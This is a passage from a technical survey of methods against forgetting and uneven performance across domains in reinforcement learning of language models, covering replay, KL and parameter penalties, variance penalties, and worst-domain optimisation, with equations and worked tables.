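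The larger weakness is where training measures the penalty. GRPO computes it on prompts from the current task. If a model learns navigation after medicine, this limits how much its navigation answers change, but its medical answers can still drift. *RL Forgets!* derives a bound that uses prompts from the old task instead:

$$\big|R^{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi) - R^{\text{old}}(\pi)\big| \le B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)}$$

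Here $\tilde\pi$ is the policy at the end of the old task, $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum answer length and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on text that $\tilde\pi$ writes for old prompts. The bound shows that $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the right quantity to control, but it is loose for long answers. With $B = 1$ and $H = 1{,}000$, an average divergence of 0.0002 still allows a loss of 32 percentage points.

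This can be true even though Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. They compared many training runs from the same starting model, and a run that greatly changes the model's behaviour on the new task will probably also change it greatly elsewhere. Divergence is therefore useful for predicting forgetting, but penalising it does not directly protect old answers. In the five-task experiment, the usual penalty raised final accuracy from 48.5 to 52.2 per cent. Luo, Wang and colleagues report that the benefit was inconsistent across their three model sizes, while the penalty always reduced learning on new tasks.

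### Replaying old episodes

A developer who can store old data has a more direct option, which is to keep some of it in the training mix. Rolnick and colleagues introduced the best-known early version for control agents, CLEAR. It saves past episodes along with the action probabilities $\mu$ and the value estimates $V_{\text{old}}$ (predictions of future return) that the agent had at the time. Half of each batch usually consists of new episodes and half of replayed ones. CLEAR applies the ordinary reinforcement learning loss to both, with weights that correct for the fact that an older policy chose the replayed actions. For replayed states it adds two further terms:

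$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RL}} + 0.01\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) + 0.005\,\big(V_\theta(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)\big)^2$$

The KL term penalises the policy for departing from its old actions. The last term does the same for the value estimates. The table shows average reward over the whole of training in the three 3D tasks:

| Training | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
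|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| In turn, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| In turn, CLEAR without the two extra terms | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| In turn, CLEAR with replay only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Most of the benefit came from replay itself, and the two extra terms added a little more. The share of replayed data sets the balance between stability and adaptation. Training entirely on replay prevented forgetting but slowed learning, especially in the keys-and-doors task. In a further test, the agent learned a new task less well under replay-only training when the task appeared late in the sequence, because it made up a small part of the stored data. With a mixture of new and old episodes, the agent learned the task equally well whenever it appeared. The memory can also be small, since keeping about one in 200 experiences caused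 only slight forgetting.

CLEAR dates from 2018 and used small networks. Recent work on language models stores prompts and has the current model answer them again. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, justify this with an identity. If $\bar\pi$ is an earlier policy and $p^{\bar\pi}(x)$ its success rate on prompt $x$, the change in performance on old task $i$ is

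$$R^i(\pi) - R^i(\bar\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_i,\ y \sim \pi}\big[r_i(x,y) - p^{\bar\pi}(x)\big]$$

The average is over old prompts $D_i$ and the current policy's answers. Replaying old prompts optimises this quantity, but training on the current task alone does not.

Their method, CoLiR, also selects which prompts to keep. It favours prompts on which training made right answers much more likely and wrong answers much less likely. If the mix of different right answers and of different wrong answers stays the same, the score of a prompt is half the change in its log-odds of success:

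$$S(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

A prompt whose success rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent scores 1.39, and one that rose from 80 to 90 per cent scores 0.41. CoLiR keeps only prompts that have both right and wrong answers at the end of training, which excludes prompts that give zero gradient. It applies the KL penalty only to replayed prompts, so the policy is free to change on the new task. On the same five datasets as *RL Forgets!*, CoLiR had the highest final accuracy of the methods compared at all three model sizes, and it stayed competitive on new tasks.

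Replay also works with supervised training, particularly if the model wrote the replayed text. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a sequence of tasks. Without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying the model's own outputs reduced the drop to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1 per cent and 0.7 points with 10 per cent. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found the least forgetting with a KL penalty on replayed text, whether that text was real data or the model's own output. In a separate test, a very small model learned four simple number tasks in turn, and replaying its own text eliminated forgetting. Developers who no longer have the original data can therefore replay the model's own output instead.

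### Tying the policy to its own past

Some changes are gradual, with no clear moment at which one task ends and another begins. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method that does not need task boundaries or stored episodes. It maintains a chain of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$. The agent acts with $\pi_1$, and each later policy changes more slowly and so retains a longer history. Neighbouring policies pull each other closer. The objective, which training maximises, is

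$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\rho_t \hat A_t - \sum_{k=1}^{N} \beta\omega^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_k^{\text{old}}) - \omega_{1,2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{k=2}^{N}\big(\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{old}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}^{\text{old}})\big)\Big]$$

The label "old" marks a policy's version before the current update, and the last policy in the chain is its own next neighbour. The first term is the usual policy gradient. The first sum slows each policy's changes, and the remaining terms tie it to its neighbours. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\omega = 4$ and eight policies, the weight against change rises from 0.5 for the first policy to 8,192 for the last. The weight $\omega_{1,2}$ determines how strongly the past constrains the acting policy.

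Kaplanis and colleagues alternated between two similar simulated robot tasks every million steps and ran each setting three times. Policy consolidation did better on average than several versions of PPO, and in the humanoid tasks it was the only method that learned both. Early learning could be slow, probably because every policy in the chain starts as a copy of the untrained one. The agent also struggled when the tasks alternated much faster.

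After each switch, all of the slow policies quickly got worse at the previous task, so they did not work as a simple archive. One likely reason is that the method measures every KL term in states that the acting policy currently visits, so, as with GRPO's penalty, nothing directly protects behaviour in old situations. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that methods of this kind can need much more memory and computation because they store and train extra policies.

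CPO avoids both stored data and extra policies by restricting individual parameters. After each task, it adds the parameters that moved the most to a protected set $S$. During the next task, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \big|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\big|$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters at the end of the previous task. The idea is that parameters that moved a lot are probably important for what the model just learned. In the five-task experiment, CPO learned new tasks about as well as GSPO and ended with a final accuracy 11.4 points higher. Protecting a random set of the same size gave almost no benefit, so the selection matters. The form of the penalty matters too. A squared penalty on the same parameters reached only 57.4 per cent, compared with 67.3, possibly because it allows many small changes to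 add up. CPO's protected set grows with every task, however, and five tasks are too few to tell whether it eventually leaves too little room for learning.

### When the right action has changed

All these methods assume that old behaviour is worth keeping. If the right action has changed, loyalty to past behaviour is an error.

In the earlier toy problem, L gives a reward of 1 only in domain A, R gives a reward of 1 only in B, S gives 0.6 in both, and the policy cannot tell the domains apart. Suppose the policy learns to choose L in A, and then the environment changes to B. If half of each batch is replay from A, L and R both have an average reward of 0.5, so training settles on S, which gives 0.6 in B where R would give 1. If three quarters of each batch is new data, R has the highest average at 0.75, so the policy adapts fully to B but gets no reward if A returns. A penalty for departing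 from old actions pulls the policy back towards L, which gives no reward in B.

*Same State, Different Task* (2021) identifies this as a general weakness of replay methods such as CLEAR, because their memory can contain the same state and action with different rewards. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They note that fitting the old action probabilities could harm performance if a task's set of actions changes, and that an agent may need to forget some skills selectively.

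Having the policy answer old prompts again, as CoLiR does, helps only if the checker is up to date. If a software library renames a function, for example, the original tests for a stored programming prompt will keep rewarding the old name. Once the tests are updated, the policy can learn the new name from the same prompt, although a KL penalty on replayed prompts will slow the change.

The best choice depends on whether the old conditions can return and whether the policy can recognise them. If they will not return, developers should delete the old data and replace the reference model. If they may return and the observations reveal which conditions apply, the policy can keep both behaviours, and replay is useful. If they may return but the observations don't reveal them, the policy needs memory to infer the current conditions from recent rewards, or it must settle for a compromise such as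 S.

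## Penalising differences in return between groups

A developer who wants similar performance in every domain can subtract a penalty from the training objective whenever returns differ between domains. This targets return consistency directly, whereas gradient projection, distillation and replay make returns more even only as a side effect. However, the penalty can also reward a policy for doing worse in its best domain.

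### Equal return as a requirement

Research on fairness supplied early versions of this idea, with groups of people in place of domains. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) requires the average total reward to be equal for a majority and a minority. In its lending example, the bank must then give loans to both groups equally often. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, allow a small difference $\epsilon$ between groups 0 and 1:

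$$\big|R^0(\pi_0) - R^1(\pi_1)\big| \le \epsilon$$

There may be no policy that meets this condition. Chi and colleagues give an example with two states that the agent can never leave, one that gives a reward at every step and one that never does. If one group starts in the first state and the other in the second, the gap between their returns is the same under every policy.

They also prove an upper bound on the gap:

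$$\big|R^0(\pi_0) - R^1(\pi_1)\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r_0 - r_1\|_\infty + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\|\pi_0(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_1(\cdot \mid s)\|_1\big] + d(\mu_0, \mu_1)\Big)$$

The three terms measure how much the groups' rewards differ for the same state and action, how differently the two policies act, and how different the visited states $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are. Using one policy for both groups removes the second term, but no policy can change the first. Chi and colleagues therefore assumed that the groups' rewards were similar and trained recommender systems to make the visited states more alike. In simulations built from film and book ratings, with users grouped by gender or age, aligning the states more often narrowed the gap but lowered the overall return.

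### Variance penalties and risk extrapolation

The variance of the returns is a convenient measure when there are more than two groups. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed such a penalty for supervised learning. If $L_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$, their method V-REx minimises

$$\sum_{d=1}^m L_d(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m)$$

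"Extrapolation" means assuming that later domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains, but more strongly. If they do, a model whose loss barely changes between the training domains should also cope with these larger differences.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with coloured digits. The model must tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape gives the right answer only 75 per cent of the time. Colour is a better guide in both training domains and a terrible one in the test domain:

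| Rule | Error, first training domain | Error, second training domain | Error, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Follow shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If error rates are used as the losses, colour has a total loss of 0.30 with a variance of 0.0025, while shape has a total loss of 0.50 with zero variance. Ordinary training therefore favours colour, but shape has the lower penalised loss once $\beta$ exceeds 80. In the actual experiment, V-REx had a training accuracy of 71.5 per cent and a test accuracy of 68.7 per cent, compared with 87.4 and 17.1 per cent for ordinary training.

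Doing worse in every training domain can therefore be worthwhile if the extra performance came from a cue that later fails. But losses also differ when one domain is noisier than another, and the variance looks the same in both cases. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can then lead to "equally bad predictions everywhere". V-REx did poorly in their tests with unequal noise, and it scored about the same as ordinary training on four standard image benchmarks. They also tested it in reinforcement learning by adding misleading features to the observations in two simulated control tasks. Over ten runs per task, it outperformed the same algorithm without the penalty.

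### Group-invariant policy learning

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, by Zheng, Shen and colleagues, brought the variance penalty to language models trained on human feedback. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and PPO trains the policy to earn high scores. Zheng and colleagues argue that PPO tends to chase quick gains on easy prompts and neglect hard ones. They want the policy to satisfy

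$$R_g(\pi) = R_{g'}(\pi) \quad \text{for all data groups } g, g'$$

Nobody labels the data groups in advance. PPO already has a critic, the network that predicts returns, and Zheng and colleagues add a classifier to its last layer. For each prompt and answer $\tau_i$, the classifier gives a probability $p_\phi(g \mid \tau_i)$ of belonging to group $g$. If $G_i$ is the return of answer $i$, the return of the group is the weighted average

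$$R_g = \frac{\sum_i p_\phi(g \mid \tau_i)\,G_i}{\sum_i p_\phi(g \mid \tau_i)}$$

Training alternates between two updates:

1. The critic update includes a term that changes the classifier so as to maximise $\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)$. This pushes the groups' returns as far apart as possible.
2. The policy update maximises the average return minus $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_M)$. This pulls the groups' returns back together.

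The main experiments use two groups, in effect an easy one and a hard one, with $\beta = 0.01$.

The classifier also sets the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\; p_\phi(\text{easy} \mid x,y)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, an answer that belongs to the easy group with probability 0.9 has a penalty coefficient of 0.045, and one with probability 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.01. The stronger penalty on easy data is meant to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model where scores are already high. The weaker penalty on hard data leaves room to explore. But the reward model may also be unreliable on hard prompts, where a weak penalty gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward.

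### Tests on Llama 2

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is small and old by current standards. The dialogue experiments used 161,000 human comparisons of answers, and the summarization experiments used Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human evaluators then compared the method's answers with those of four alternatives. One of these was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses according to GPT-4, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

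| Opponent | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.9 / 19.8 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 9.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| DPO | 29.6 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |

Human evaluators gave similar verdicts. PPO without a KL penalty was a weak baseline on the dialogue data, where its training became unstable and it tended to write meaningless text. The comparisons with DPO and with PPO plus a KL penalty are more informative. The new method beat both, except on harmful prompts, where it tied with DPO.

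An ablation separated the two parts of the method. These are the wins minus the losses against PPO with a KL penalty, in percentage points:

| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty and adaptive KL | 14.5 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Variance penalty, fixed KL | 6.7 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive KL, no variance penalty | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The variance penalty contributed more than the adaptive KL penalty, and using both gave a larger margin than the sum of their separate margins. On the same inferred groups, an objective that maximises the worse group's return had margins of only 9.3, 7.3 and 3.1.

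Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on a different set of harmful prompts and tested the model trained on Reddit posts on news articles. The method's win rates mostly rose, though on summaries they fell slightly against DPO and supervised fine-tuning. Against PPO without a KL penalty, it lost 12.8 per cent of the comparisons on news summaries, down from 32.2 per cent on Reddit posts.

These win rates do not measure consistency. Each one averages comparisons of two models' responses to the same prompt, so a policy can win more often while its own results become less even. Win rates also do not measure absolute quality, so both models may have become worse on news articles, with PPO declining further. A plot of returns during training gives more direct evidence of consistency. It shows the gap between the easy and hard groups narrowing, but the method itself inferred those groups.

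The judging also has weaknesses. GPT-4 was instructed to assess potential harm, even in summaries, so a win there does not necessarily mean that a summary is more accurate or complete. The human evaluators also considered usefulness and quality, so their agreement with GPT-4 is reassuring. The significance tests are less reassuring because they compare the results with an even split between wins, ties and losses. With enough comparisons, two equally good models that tie 60 per cent of the time and win 20 per cent each would also produce results significantly different from that split.

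### Levelling down

A variance penalty can reduce inequality by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone. Suppose two groups are equally common and three policies earn these returns:

| Policy | Returns | Mean | Variance | Mean minus $\beta$ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 4 | 6 | 4 | $6 - 4\beta$ |
| B | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 | $4$ |
| C | 6 and 5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | $5.5 - 0.25\beta$ |

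If $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, B scores higher than A, even though it halves the stronger group's return and leaves the weaker group's at 4. The penalty is meant to favour policies like C, which raises the lower return from 4 to 5 and scores higher than A once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13. The risk of selecting a policy like B is greatest when the weaker group's return cannot rise, because then no policy like C exists.

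For two equally common groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap. Raising the stronger group's return therefore changes the objective at the rate

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}\big)$$

which is positive only while the gap is below $1/\beta$. Beyond that point, the objective rewards a policy for throwing return away. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the weaker group stuck at 4, the best return for the stronger group is 6, even if 8 is available.

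With $\beta = 0.01$, the tolerated gap is 100. Zheng and colleagues limit reward scores to the range from −5 to 5, so the gap in ordinary returns stays far below 100 unless the KL terms are very large. The penalty then changes the groups' weights in the policy update only slightly. For example, a gap of 2 gives the weaker group a weight of 0.51 and the stronger group 0.49. Such a small shift had a surprisingly clear effect on win rates. The printed formula for a group's return may explain this, because it adds up the remaining return at every token, weighted by the token's probability. If the code does the same, gaps between groups could be many times larger, especially for long answers.

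Larger weights worked less well. With $\beta = 1$, the method lost to PPO with a KL penalty by 36.9 to 27.4 per cent on harmful prompts and by 33.3 to 23.7 per cent on summaries. On summaries it was already slightly behind at $\beta = 0.05$. Either levelling down or unstable training would produce this pattern. Win rates cannot distinguish the two explanations, but each group's returns at each weight would.

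Levelling down is not always a mistake, because a policy that gives up return in training may be giving up a shortcut, as in the coloured digits example. A developer can check by testing the policy in a domain not used in training, since training returns alone are not enough to tell. An objective that maximises the worst-domain return, instead of penalising variance, never scores B above A.

### Do rewards from different groups share a scale?

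The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the units of reward. If all rewards double, policy A's returns become 16 and 8. Their mean doubles to 12, but their variance quadruples to 16, so B overtakes A at $\beta = 0.25$ instead of 0.5. A weight that works with one reward model may therefore be far too strong with another.

Comparing scores across prompts raises a deeper difficulty. Reward models of the kind that Zheng and colleagues use learn the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the same prompt $x$:

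$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Human comparisons constrain only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so a reward model could add 4 points to every answer about medicine and fit the comparisons equally well. They do not determine whether answers about medicine should average 8 and answers about law 4, or both should average 4. This does not affect which policy maximises average return, because the extra points do not change which medical answer is best. But the variance between the two domains' average returns would be 4 in the first case and 0 in the second for the same policy.

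Rewards from automatic checkers have clearer units. In work on transfer between domains, Yang and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise in every domain. Even with the same units, equal returns are not necessarily a sensible target, because a model might solve 99 per cent of simple arithmetic problems and 40 per cent of olympiad problems and be doing as well as it can on both. A different team, also cited as Yang and colleagues, notes in a study of training order that rewards from different domains may represent different objectives.

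GRPO's normalisation does not solve the problem, because it makes the advantages average zero for every prompt. Yu and colleagues, for example, use a separate checker for each domain and then standardise the rewards within each rollout group. This puts the advantages on a common scale, but a penalty on differences in average advantage would always be zero, so the penalty has to use the raw rewards.

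It is fairer to compare the policy's score in each domain with what is achievable there, such as a specialist's score, as Ma and colleagues did for distillation. This requires labelled domains and an extra training run for each domain.

### Inferring groups without labels

If labels are missing, a variance penalty can work only if an algorithm finds groups that reveal the policy's shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that in supervised learning this is impossible in general without further information or assumptions. In their example, a model predicts a label from two cues, and the data come in equal parts from two environments. The table shows how often each cue matches the label in two possible worlds:

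| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Cue 2 | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

The reliable cue is the one that stays constant, so a model should use cue 1 in World 1 and cue 2 in World 2. But once someone pools the environments and deletes the environment labels, both worlds produce the same data. Cue 1 matches the label 75 per cent of the time and cue 2 matches it 85 per cent of the time, and each combination of cues and label is as common in one world as in the other. Any algorithm that receives only the pooled data will therefore make the same choice in both worlds and be wrong in one of them.

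An experiment with digits confirmed this. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL, which first trains an ordinary model, then divides the data so that this model appears as inconsistent as possible. EIIL reached a test accuracy of 67.2 per cent when shape was the reliable cue, but only 17.8 per cent when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which had the true environment labels, reached 66.4 and 84.7 per cent respectively.

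Lin and colleagues also show that an algorithm can go wrong if its groups are allowed to depend on the outcome. Suppose a reliable cue matches the label 75 per cent of the time. If one group contains the examples where it matches and another contains the rest, the cue is always right in the first group and never in the second, so it looks completely unreliable.

Groups based on returns have the same weakness. Suppose domains A and B both produce returns of 2 or 8 with equal probability, by luck. The average is 5 in each, so the domains don't differ. But a classifier that can group episodes freely will put the 8s together and the 2s together, and the variance between group averages is then 9. The classifier of Zheng and colleagues uses both the prompt and the answer, so it could even put a good and a bad answer to the same prompt in different groups. The penalty would then discourage variation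 in general instead of differences between domains. The critic's features limit how finely the classifier can divide the data, which may keep the groups closer to real types of prompt.

The remedy in *ZIN* is to infer groups only from additional information, such as the time or place of data collection. This information must not help to predict the label once the reliable cues are known, and for every unreliable cue it must allow some division of the data into groups between which that cue's relation to the label differs. One test was to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was misleadingly linked to gender. Accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6 per cent both with ordinary training and when the method could use one extra attribute of the person, but it rose to 63.5 with four attributes and 67.3 with seven. Invariant risk minimization with groups based on the true gender labels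 reached 75.0. For a language model, the source or date of a prompt might serve the same purpose as these attributes.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two requirements for the groups. The relation between each misleading cue and the label must differ between groups, and the mix of labels must be the same in every group. The usual division into a majority of examples that fit the misleading cue and a minority that don't can violate both requirements. In a well-known language dataset, for instance, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other.

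The requirement about misleading cues can fail when there are two such cues. Suppose colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time and a small patch in the image matches it 80 per cent of the time, independently of colour once the label is known. A model that takes shortcuts follows the stronger cue, so the majority group consists of the images where colour matches the label. The patch matches the label 80 per cent of the time in both groups, so it looks reliable and the invariance penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

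Chen and colleagues tested this with coloured and patched digits, where shape alone allows an accuracy of 75 per cent. EIIL scored 50.6 per cent, the same as ordinary training. Their method, SCILL, divides the data more finely until the predictions of a model that relies on shortcuts no longer help to predict the label within any group. It then reweights the examples to balance the labels. SCILL scored 62.5 per cent with the same invariance penalty as EIIL.

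These results concern classifiers, so they apply to policies only by analogy, but they suggest that a single division into easy and hard prompts can miss a second shortcut. Using more groups did not reliably help in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. With ten groups instead of two, their method's margin over PPO with a KL penalty rose from 14.5 to 31.4 points on harmful prompts but fell from 16.4 to 7.3 on summaries.

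### Comparing whole return distributions

Two patients can have the same average return but face different risks. For example, one might always gain five healthy years from a treatment plan, while another is equally likely to gain none or ten. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise differences between whole distributions of returns. They apply this to treating high blood pressure, where each patient is a separate decision process and the return is the number of quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and later years count for less.

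The method has four steps:

1. A clustering algorithm divides patients into groups with low, intermediate and high risk of heart attack or stroke.
2. A first round of training estimates each patient's return distribution without any penalty. The patient with the highest average return in each group becomes the reference.
3. Further training adds a penalty on the distance between the two most different patients in each group.
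4. If a patient's estimated distribution is still too far from the reference, the algorithm mixes it with that patient's previous estimate. If this cannot bring it close enough, the algorithm mixes the previous estimate with the reference instead.

Chen and Marrero call their distance the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If one patient is certain to gain 10 years and another is certain to gain 18, the distance is 8. KL divergence is infinite in this case, because the distributions do not overlap. The printed formula, however, is

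$$\Big(\sum_d \big[F_i(z_d) - F_j(z_d)\big]^2\,\Delta z\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $F_i(z_d)$ is the probability that patient $i$'s return is at most $z_d$, and $\Delta z$ is the spacing between the possible returns. This is the Cramér distance, which equals $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ in the example. It also remains finite when distributions do not overlap, but it grows more slowly as they move apart.

The test used simulated patients based on US health survey data from people aged 50 to 54. The table compares the method with the same algorithm without a penalty:

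| Risk group | Best-off patient, no penalty | Best-off patient, with penalty | Worst-off patient, no penalty | Worst-off patient, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.35 | 32.35 | 29.75 | 31.82 |
| Intermediate | 26.63 | 26.63 | 24.46 | 26.26 |
| High | 19.78 | 19.78 | 17.06 | 19.37 |

On these figures, the worst-off patients gain about two years and the best-off lose nothing, so there is no levelling down. There was when Chen and Marrero replaced their distance with KL divergence. In the high-risk group, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.5 narrowed the gap from 1.83 to 0.25 years, but the worst-off patient fell from 16.13 to 13.37 years and the best-off from 17.96 to 13.62. The distance may not be the only cause of these poor results, because even with a penalty weight of zero, the best-off low-risk patient scored 28.69 in that experiment and 32.35 in the main one.

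The absolute numbers are hard to believe. Each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, so a total of 32.35 would require about 116 further years in full health. The mixing step also calls for caution, because it changes the estimate of a patient's outcome, not the outcome itself. If the estimate averages 10 years and the reference is 18, mixing them in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1 raises the estimate to 10.8. Repeating the step brings it ever closer to 18, whether or not any treatment could achieve that. Chen and Marrero prove that the estimates approach the reference, but this does not guarantee that patients' outcomes will, since Chi and colleagues showed that sometimes no policy can achieve equal returns.

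## Training for the worst-performing domain

Maximising the worst-domain return, $\min_d R^d(\pi)$, helps the weakest domain more directly than a variance penalty, which can pull the best return down to match the worst. Lowering the return in a strong domain never raises this objective. However, training then depends heavily on one domain, which may be noisy or too hard to learn.

### A game over domain weights

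Pooled training maximises a weighted sum of returns with fixed weights. Worst-domain training uses the least favourable weights instead:

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{z \in \Delta}\, \sum_d z_d\, R^d(\pi) \;=\; \max_\pi\, \min_d\, R^d(\pi)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is never below its smallest term, and putting all the weight on the lowest return reaches that term. The left side is a game in which the policy maximizes the weighted sum and an adversary chooses weights to minimize it. Researchers call this approach group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO). In the earlier toy problem, action S solves the game because it earns 0.6 in both domains, so no choice of weights can lower its average.

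In practice, training alternates between the players. The policy takes a gradient step on the weighted returns, and the adversary then moves weight towards the weaker domains. Ramesh and colleagues give each domain a number $\xi_d$, called a logit, and update it as follows:

$$z_d = \frac{e^{\xi_d}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_j}}, \qquad \xi_d \leftarrow \xi_d - \beta\, z_d\Big(R^d - \sum_j z_j R^j\Big)$$

A domain whose return is below the weighted average gains weight. The table works through two rounds with $\beta = 5$ and invented returns:

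| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Return in round 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Return in round 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

In round 1 the average return is 0.5, so the logits move from zero to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In round 2 the weighted average is still about 0.5, and the logits move to −0.78, −0.08 and 0.87. Domain C keeps gaining weight even though its return has almost doubled, because that return is still below the average.

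For a closely related weight update, Panaganti and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the policy averaged over all rounds approaches the best possible value. With suitable step sizes, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The proof requires convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex, so the result makes the method reasonable for real policies but does not guarantee that it will work.

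### Limiting the gap between tasks

Multi-Task GRPO, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, starts from a limit on the gap between returns. With $K$ tasks, the policy should solve

$$\max_\pi\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K R^k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |R^k(\pi) - R^j(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } k, j$$

To turn this into a game, they introduce a price $\mu_{kj} \ge 0$ for each ordered pair of tasks, which applies when the return on task $k$ exceeds the return on task $j$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Collecting the terms for each task gives a weighted sum of returns plus $\varepsilon \sum_{k,j} \mu_{kj}$, with weights

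$$z_k = \frac{1}{K} - \sum_j \mu_{kj} + \sum_j \mu_{jk}$$

Each price moves weight from the stronger task to the weaker one. The weights always add up to 1, and the smallest total price that produces a given set of weights is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |z_k - 1/K|$, the amount of weight moved away from an equal split. The final objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi\, \min_{z \in \Delta}\, \sum_{k=1}^K z_k R^k(\pi) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^K \Big|z_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big|$$

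This relaxes the original problem, because $\Delta$ excludes negative weights. A negative weight would reward the policy for doing worse on a strong task, which is how a strict limit on the gap can cause levelling down.

The relaxed problem has a simple interpretation. The adversary gains by moving weight from a task to the weakest one only if their returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Its best choice leaves the policy with

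$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \min\big(R^k,\ R_{\min} + \varepsilon\big)$$

which is the average return after capping every task at $\varepsilon$ above the weakest. With $\varepsilon = 0$ it is the worst-task return, and with a large $\varepsilon$ it is the ordinary average. Take the three policies from the discussion of variance penalties, with returns of 8 and 4, 4 and 4, and 6 and 5. For $\varepsilon = 1$ they score 4.5, 4 and 5.5. The strict limit would rule out the first policy and prefer the second to it, even though the second helps nobody.

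### Collapse, and weights that depend on improvement

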